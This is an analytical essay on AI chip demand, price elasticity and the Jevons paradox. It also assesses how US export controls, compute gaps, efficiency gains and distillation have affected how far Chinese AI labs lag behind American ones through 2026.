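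AI prices have moved in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, cost $1.20 per million output tokens after a price cut in July 2026, according to Forkast. Willison reported that its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.50 by the autumn, and that Google had scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5 (Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*). A given level of ability keeps getting cheaper while the most capable models get more expensive, so an average price for all tokens obscures both trends.

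Some customers have reached the limits of their AI budgets. Rogelberg writes that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports similar restraint at Amazon. A company that always spends exactly its budget has an elasticity of one. If the price of tokens halves, it buys twice as many, and its demand for chips stays the same.

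Investors also became harder to please. In January 2025 they had asked whether AI companies would need so many chips, but by October 2026 their concern was whether the chips would pay for themselves. Chittum reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% on 29 October after its revenue and earnings missed expectations, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% later that day, after its results also disappointed and showed that it was spending far more cash than it brought in.

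Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The fall in share prices therefore does not show that demand for chips has dropped. But companies are buying many of these chips for customers they expect to have later. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of the four large buyers, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. These buyers can keep increasing their spending at this rate only if their revenue catches up or they borrow the money.

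### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Epoch AI argued that rising investment directly contradicts the idea that better algorithms reduce spending on compute, because that spending had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. Both trends continued in 2026, but this doesn't show what would have happened without the efficiency gains.

Suppose that new products and new customers would have made chip use grow eightfold in a year if efficiency had stayed the same, but methods also become three times as efficient and the elasticity is 0.5. By the formula, efficiency alone cuts chip use by 42%. Chip use still grows 4.6-fold, so efficiency and total chip use rise together even though the efficiency gain reduced demand. Growth in total chip use does refute the fear of January 2025 that savings from better algorithms would outweigh everything else that makes demand grow, but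 it does not show that the savings added to demand.

To measure the elasticity, economists need prices that change for reasons unrelated to demand. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came fairly close by using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Several providers often run the same open model at different prices. The researchers held quality constant by tracking daily price changes for identical models. They found an elasticity of 1.11, at which a tenfold efficiency gain would raise chip use by only about 30%.

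The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower than for a single provider, because some of the business a provider gains by cutting its price comes from other providers of the same model and does not add to total demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. They did not rule one out in the long run, because a company may need months to decide whether to use AI and to build software around it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. At the provider level, that range allows for either a large saving of chips or a large increase in their use.

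The same researchers found that the price of a model of GPT-4's quality had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price developers paid per token stayed fairly constant. Buyers evidently preferred better models to cheaper ones. But even programmers, who used much stronger models on average than people who wanted translations, mostly used models below the frontier. Translation may be close to the saturation that Epoch AI described.

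Another test came on 30 July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of Terra, a stronger model, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) says the company was passing on efficiency gains. A temporary half-price offer on OpenRouter brought the total discounts to 90% and 60%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and that of Terra 5.6-fold, which implies elasticities of roughly 1.1 and 1.9.

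About three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other labs. Most of those labs' token counts still rose, so some of the additional use must have been new, but nobody knows how fast rivals would have grown without OpenAI's discounts. When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their average use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Both had been on sale only since 9 July, and developers were still adopting them for reasons other than price, which makes it hard to calculate an elasticity from this episode.

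OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, and many of its customers use it to find low prices, so these elasticities may overstate how strongly other buyers respond to price. The available measurements put the market's short-run elasticity near or below one. It may well be higher over several years, but the evidence for that is the potential market for AI labour, not a measured response to lower prices.

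### When the supply of chips is capped

A company that can buy chips freely responds to rising demand by buying more. In a country with a fixed number of chips, a tenfold efficiency gain lets those chips do ten times as much work, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity determines how far the price must fall before people want all that work, and so how much each chip earns. To sell E times as much, suppliers must cut the price by a factor of E^(1/e), so earnings per chip change by a factor of

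E × E^(−1/e) = E^(1 − 1/e)

After a tenfold efficiency gain, each chip earns 2.2 times as much as before if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but only a tenth as much if it is 0.5. When demand is elastic, efficiency makes a chip shortage more costly, because each missing chip would have earned more, and companies have a stronger reason to rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. When demand is inelastic, efficiency eases the shortage.

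Rising demand outside China can tighten the cap. The January 2026 rule requires sellers to certify that exports to China will not delay orders from their American customers, which is hard to do when those customers are already waiting for chips. Nvidia does not need Chinese buyers to meet its forecast, which assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

Within a lab, the shortage becomes a choice between users and research. Imagine a lab with 100 chips that uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. It then finds a method that halves the computing needed for each answer. What it has left for research depends on what it does with the price and how its customers respond:

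| What the lab does | Chips serving users | Chips left for research |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price and serves the same demand | 30 | 70 |
| Halves its price, elasticity 0.5 | 42 | 58 |
| Halves its price, elasticity 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Halves its price, elasticity 1.5 | 85 | 15 |

An unrestricted lab in the last row would buy 25 more chips and keep its research going. The capped lab has to turn customers away, keep its price high or give up experiments. If it serves people for free, it cannot reduce demand by raising its price, so it has to set limits, as DeepSeek did in November 2026. A single lab should also expect a higher elasticity of demand than the market as a whole, because a price cut attracts its competitors' customers.

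The capped lab is still better off with the efficient method, since it can always choose the first row and almost double its research compute. But by doing so it gives up revenue and users. A Jevons effect makes these losses larger but does not take away the saving.

A lab that publishes its weights can also leave much of the serving to others. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 providers offered some open models, running them on their own chips. According to a July 2026 CNBC investigation cited by Forkast, Chinese models accounted for 46% of American companies' token use on OpenRouter. When American providers run these models, Chinese efficiency creates demand for chips in American data centres, and the Chinese lab can keep its own chips for research. But the lab may earn little from that use unless its licence entitles it to payment.

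The Jevons paradox concerns the total number of chips in use, and supporters of the controls are sometimes too quick to draw conclusions from it about who has the best models. When two labs share their methods, the gap in capability between them depends on the ratio of their compute, not on the elasticity of demand for chips.

Demand for chips could rise sharply even if having more compute than a rival did little to improve a lab's models. If a moderately sized training run were enough to produce an excellent model, most new chips would go to serving users, and a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips could have an equally good model but fewer customers. Conversely, if demand for routine AI services levelled off, efficiency gains could reduce the total number of chips in use, while a lab with eight times its rival's compute could still train a better model.

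Demand can affect capability indirectly. If cheaper AI increases total spending on it, a leading American lab can use the extra revenue to buy more chips, while a capped Chinese lab cannot, so the ratio between their computing power grows each year. This depends on the leader investing the money in training and research, and on the follower remaining capped. But if the data centres of 2026 do not pay for themselves, American labs will have to slow their purchases, however efficient the algorithms become.

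## How Chinese labs have fared under the controls

By December 2026 Chinese labs had spent three years under rules that covered the H800, long enough to compare each argument with what happened. If better algorithms can replace chips, Chinese models should have stayed close behind American ones, or moved closer, even as the gap in chips widened. They should also have been cheap to run, and new ones should have kept coming out on time as chips got scarcer. If algorithms multiply whatever chips a lab has, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the ratio of American to Chinese compute grew. Labs short of chips should have had to raise prices or turn users away, and their big new models should have been delayed.

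Azhar and Petrovic, whose article 虎嗅网 carried in Chinese translation, estimate that the American AI industry had three times as much usable compute as China's in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of four or five months in 2023 and eight to ten in 2026. By the multiplier argument, the widening hardware gap should have lengthened Chinese labs' lag by only about four months.

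In January 2025 Heim and Huang warned against judging the controls too early. They counted October 2023 as the real start, because the H800 was about as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centres that they had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang thought the controls would begin to hurt when the Chinese companies needed to upgrade or expand. Even then, they expected the controls to affect any single training run less than the industry as a whole, including how many users it could serve and how much training data it could generate.

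Heim and Huang said what to look for, which makes it harder for supporters of the controls to explain away a disappointing result as delay. They expected the hardware gap to widen, and it did. They also wrote that the controls would significantly affect Chinese frontier models if the next generation took 100,000 chips to train. Most models have apparently not needed that many. Kaplan says most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which 20,000 H800s could perform in five months at the speed DeepSeek reported for V3.

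### Three months behind, or eight

By the most recent estimate, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

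A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. If Moonshot released a model every six months and each was 64 days behind at release, its lag would average about five months and peak at eight. An estimate made just after a release will therefore show a much shorter lag than one made just before.

Broader comparisons come out near that average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index, and 4.4 months behind on METR's measure of task length. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one headline index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe this result and repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, where the lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka measured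 the gap on 3 December 2026 and found that it was still three months.

The choice of benchmark also affects the trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks should be used to judge all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leading models score close to full marks on an old test, other models catch up on it without necessarily getting closer on the leaders' newer capabilities. This is a reason for caution about the most dramatic figure supporting the substitution argument. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened the controls.

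The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the abilities governments most want to keep from rivals. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, though neither completed the hardest network.

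Apart from Asia Society's figure, these estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. They leave out the closed models of ByteDance, the Chinese company with the most compute. They also date a model from the release of its weights, though it may be in use earlier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in October. Both choices make China look further behind than it is. Raschka points out that unreleased American models make China look closer, because a lab may have reached a given score well before it released a model with that score.

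Still, none of these series shows the lag growing by about four months as the compute ratio rose from three to eight. Either Chinese labs made up the difference somehow, or the ratio that matters for the best models did not grow that much. Epoch AI leaned towards the second explanation in April 2026. It guessed, without much confidence, that the lag had stayed about the same because the overall compute gap had. The gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically.

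Having many chips doesn't guarantee a good model, either. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips and faces no export controls, yet when it released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, Raschka found it 175 days behind the closed frontier. Moonshot did far better with much less hardware. Amazon may not have put much of its compute into Ergo, but the comparison is still some evidence against ranking labs by how many chips they have.

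### Four to seven times as much capability per chip

Azhar and Petrovic think Chinese labs made up the difference through efficiency. In the article on 虎嗅网, they start from an estimate that Chinese labs had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as American labs had two years before. American labs had used most of theirs for training in 2023, while perhaps half of China's was now serving users. That left Chinese labs with as much compute for training as American labs had in mid-2023. If capability depended only on training compute, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. But DeepSeek put the gap on benchmarks at three to six months, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the scaling law predicts.

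Their other numbers give roughly the same range. If the United States was eight times ahead and China was two years behind, American compute must have grown about 2.8-fold a year. A lag of seven months instead of 24 to 30 means Chinese labs did without 17 to 23 months of that growth, a factor of 4.4 to 7.3 in compute.

But the calculation assumes that training efficiency stays constant, when in fact it improves. A Chinese lab that matched a seven-month-old American model could use methods published or otherwise made known in those seven months. At the usual rates of three- to sixfold a year, shared methods would have improved by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8. Adjusting for this leaves an advantage of between 1.4 and 3.7. American labs also had many more users in 2025 than in 2023, so their training compute grew more slowly than their total compute. If they too were spending half their total compute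 on users, the advantage halves to between 0.7 and 1.8. At the lower end, Chinese labs would be less efficient than American ones.

The eightfold ratio is uncertain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. These figures count chips by location, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. If the chips inside China are only 70% of what those companies use, the ratio falls to about five to one (or somewhat more, since American companies also use foreign data centres). Uncounted smuggled chips would lower it further.

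The lag formula gives the advantage a follower would need, beyond the methods everyone shares, to explain a given lag. The ranges below again assume that each year methods improve three- to sixfold and the leader's compute grows 4.1-fold. A number below one means the follower uses its chips less efficiently than the leader.

| Observed lag | Advantage needed if the leader has 8 times the compute | Advantage needed if it has 20 times the compute |
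|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 to 4.3 | 9.0 to 10.7 |
| 5 months | 2.1 to 2.8 | 5.3 to 7.0 |
| 8 months | 0.9 to 1.5 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| 12 months | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

If the compute ratio is eight to one, an eight-month lag therefore hardly needs explaining. A five-month lag does, and a three-month lag would need a considerable advantage on the Chinese labs' side. Mozilla's fit to METR's data also suggests that the gap in effective compute is smaller than eight to one. In that fit, closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, which corresponds to about 2.5 times the effective compute under the formula of Ho and colleagues.

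Chinese labs therefore seem to be getting more out of their compute, perhaps by a factor of two or three, unless the relevant compute ratio is smaller than the national figures suggest. This gain need not come from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency, because most advances in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen.

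### Cheap tokens

The case for Chinese ingenuity is stronger in inference. Semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, about tenfold. He said they did this by summarising the most relevant tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Flash also stores some numbers in 4 bits and the rest in 8. According to 虎嗅网, it needs a tenth as much memory for inference as the previous generation and performs better.

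In May 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, the larger version. Azhar and Petrovic considered it comparable in some respects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output. Chinese labs are probably not just selling at a loss, since Z.ai reports a gross margin of 50% on a similarly cheap model.

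Such price ratios exaggerate the difference in computing costs, because American labs with more demand than they can meet have little reason to charge close to cost. The price gap is also much smaller for the best models. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much.

Many buyers don't need the best model. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks the company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. For those tasks, which need only a fixed level of capability, efficiency has replaced chips, as expected under the substitution argument. American models were still better at the most complex tasks.

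The volume of use is harder to reconcile with Heim and Huang's expectation that the controls would limit how many people Chinese AI could serve. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese systems were processing about 9 quadrillion tokens a month by February 2026, compared with about 4 quadrillion for the main Western suppliers. The March figure from China's National Data Administration is less than half as high, but even that would put China level with the West on a fraction of the chips. The tokens are not equivalent, however, because most Chinese models are much smaller than the leading American ones, and a model with a tenth as many active parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

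### What Liang told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, reportedly gave a gloomier account than these comparisons suggest. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes minutes, leaked in July 2026, of an investor meeting for the company's latest funding round. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are genuine. According to them, Liang attributed every difference between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek reportedly believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had reached comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. It wanted to cut the lag to three to six months.

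This is far longer than the three-to-six-month gap that DeepSeek reported on benchmarks. Liang may have been thinking of practical work rather than test scores, or allowing for models that American labs had not released. He also had a reason to blame compute, because investors can pay for chips more easily than for talent. But he had no obvious reason to tell investors that his company was further behind than they thought.

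If the minutes are accurate, they fit the multiplier argument well. If the leaders have 20 times DeepSeek's compute and methods are fully shared, the lag formula gives 11 to 14 months. DeepSeek could therefore be where Liang put it without being unusually efficient. If the true lag is 18 months, it uses its compute less efficiently than the leaders. To get within three to six months of them without more chips, it would need methods four to eleven times better than theirs.

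According to the minutes, DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Eighteen months earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Hopper chips. Both figures could be right if many of the 50,000 were H20s, since almost seven H20s are needed to match the computing performance of one H100. Otherwise, DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Amodei assumed when he argued that it was not very far behind American labs in hardware.

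The deliveries came just after DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, in which it raised more than $7 billion. By 2026 money was evidently part of the problem, and not only for DeepSeek, though Liang had said in 2024 that it never was. Azhar and Petrovic write that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes the shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. It notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the compute gap would exist without the controls, although investors might also put more money into Chinese labs if the labs could buy the chips they wanted.

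Liang said that the largest models now have roughly 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all its new funding on compute. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement about 10^26 FLOP, because training a model with 800 billion active parameters on as much text as V3 would take 7 × 10^25 FLOP, at about six operations per parameter per token.

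The second half of the claim is more doubtful. At V3's speed and rental price, that run would cost about $100 million, or 1.4% of what DeepSeek had just raised, and 20,000 H800s could finish it in three and a half months. Liang must have meant more than one training run. A lab also needs compute for experiments at nearly the same scale, for reinforcement learning afterwards, and for serving a model that takes about 20 times as much arithmetic per token as V3. DeepSeek may lack compute for these other uses even though it owns enough chips for the final run.

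### After the November rule

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is the sharpest change in Chinese labs' access to chips since the US government stopped sales of the H800. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that such centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had expected the amount to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

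So far, Chinese companies have mostly warned of possible effects. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on 18 November that a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The next day, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

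The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources on two labs' release schedules. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

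According to the lag formula, losing 30% of its compute would set the average Chinese lab back by only about six weeks. A start-up that rents most of its chips would lose more. If Moonshot had half the compute and its interval between models doubled as a result, the formula would add about three months to its lag. A simple count of days gives the same increase. A model that starts 64 days behind and has no successor for a year is on average eight months behind, instead of five. This would be a serious setback for Moonshot, but it may matter less to the American government, depending on what the government would do with three extra months.

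Beijing has also contributed to the shortage. According to Kok and colleagues, it refused to let in a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, as part of its push to make companies buy Chinese chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the shipment equaled 30 times the compute in the DeepSeek minutes and more than half of the compute Chinese companies were renting abroad.

Chinese chips cannot yet replace those restricted by the controls. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former American official Chris McGuire predicted in 2025 that Huawei would have no chip as good as the H100 until late 2027. That seems to have been too pessimistic, since Azhar and Petrovic describe Huawei's Ascend 950PR, launched in March 2026, as roughly comparable to the H100. But McGuire thought quantity would be a harder problem than quality, and so far he has been right. Huawei planned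 to ship 750,000 of the new chips in 2026, about a tenth of what Nvidia sold in 2025. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips.

Users have also noticed the shortage through DeepSeek's limits on free users, which Lim describes. These limits are weaker evidence about the controls, because labs with plenty of chips also restrict free use when demand is high.

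### Learning from the leader's models

Chinese labs can also benefit from American compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than teaching the same skills from scratch. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models since 2024 using subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies claimed that distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate V3's training cost. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientific work.

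Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation can save. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At Opus 4.6's output price, those tokens would cost about $2.4 million, which is trivial compared with a research budget. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

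That is about the size of the unexplained advantage in the table above. A lab with an eighth of the leader's compute needs a twofold or threefold advantage to be only five months behind, and distillation alone might provide it. Outsiders can't currently tell how much of the advantage comes from distillation and how much from better methods.

American labs can partly limit distillation by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private, but they cannot do the same with ideas in published papers. The Business Times reports that safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed Chinese development and helped delay GLM-5.5 before the new chip rule had any effect. A lab that learns from the leader's answers also has trouble overtaking the leader. Its models may do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, which Epoch AI suspects is true of distilled models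 in general. This gap could help explain why Liang thought DeepSeek was so much further behind than its test scores suggested.

### Evidence that separates the two arguments

A good Chinese model does not show that the controls have failed. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* expected competitive Chinese models because American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier ones. It compares a country short of chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but cannot make it in large numbers or easily try out new products. Low prices fit both arguments, since a lab with efficient models can charge little for each answer and still run out of chips. Liang's complaints also fit both, because nobody on the substitution side claims that DeepSeek would turn down more hardware.

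The steady lag is better evidence for substitution, at least in the loose sense that something other than chips kept Chinese labs close while the American lead in chips grew. It is not strong evidence that Chinese algorithms are better, because distillation could also explain it and the compute gap between the best labs may not have widened. A Chinese model that took the lead would be much more convincing, because it is hard to overtake the leader by copying it. No open model in Raschka's comparison has taken the lead.

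Release dates are a poor guide to a lab's progress unless one separates new base models from improvements to old ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Judged by these dates, the company was speeding up, but GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the overdue GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about three trillion. Z.ai says that a new design lets the smaller model perform like one with two or three trillion. The design runs some layers twice, which saves memory but requires roughly a third more arithmetic per token. It was a clever way for Z.ai to keep releasing better models while its large one was late.

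The release of GLM-5.5 will be weak evidence about the effect of chip shortages, because both stricter safeguards against distillation and the loss of rented chips have delayed it. A comparison among Chinese labs would be more useful. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the November rule, since they invested early in their own data centres, and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most. Because all of these companies face the same safeguards and read the same papers, chips will be the most likely reason if the start-ups fall behind the large companies during 2027. If Moonshot loses its overseas compute and still releases its next major model after six months, that will be the best evidence yet for the substitution argument.
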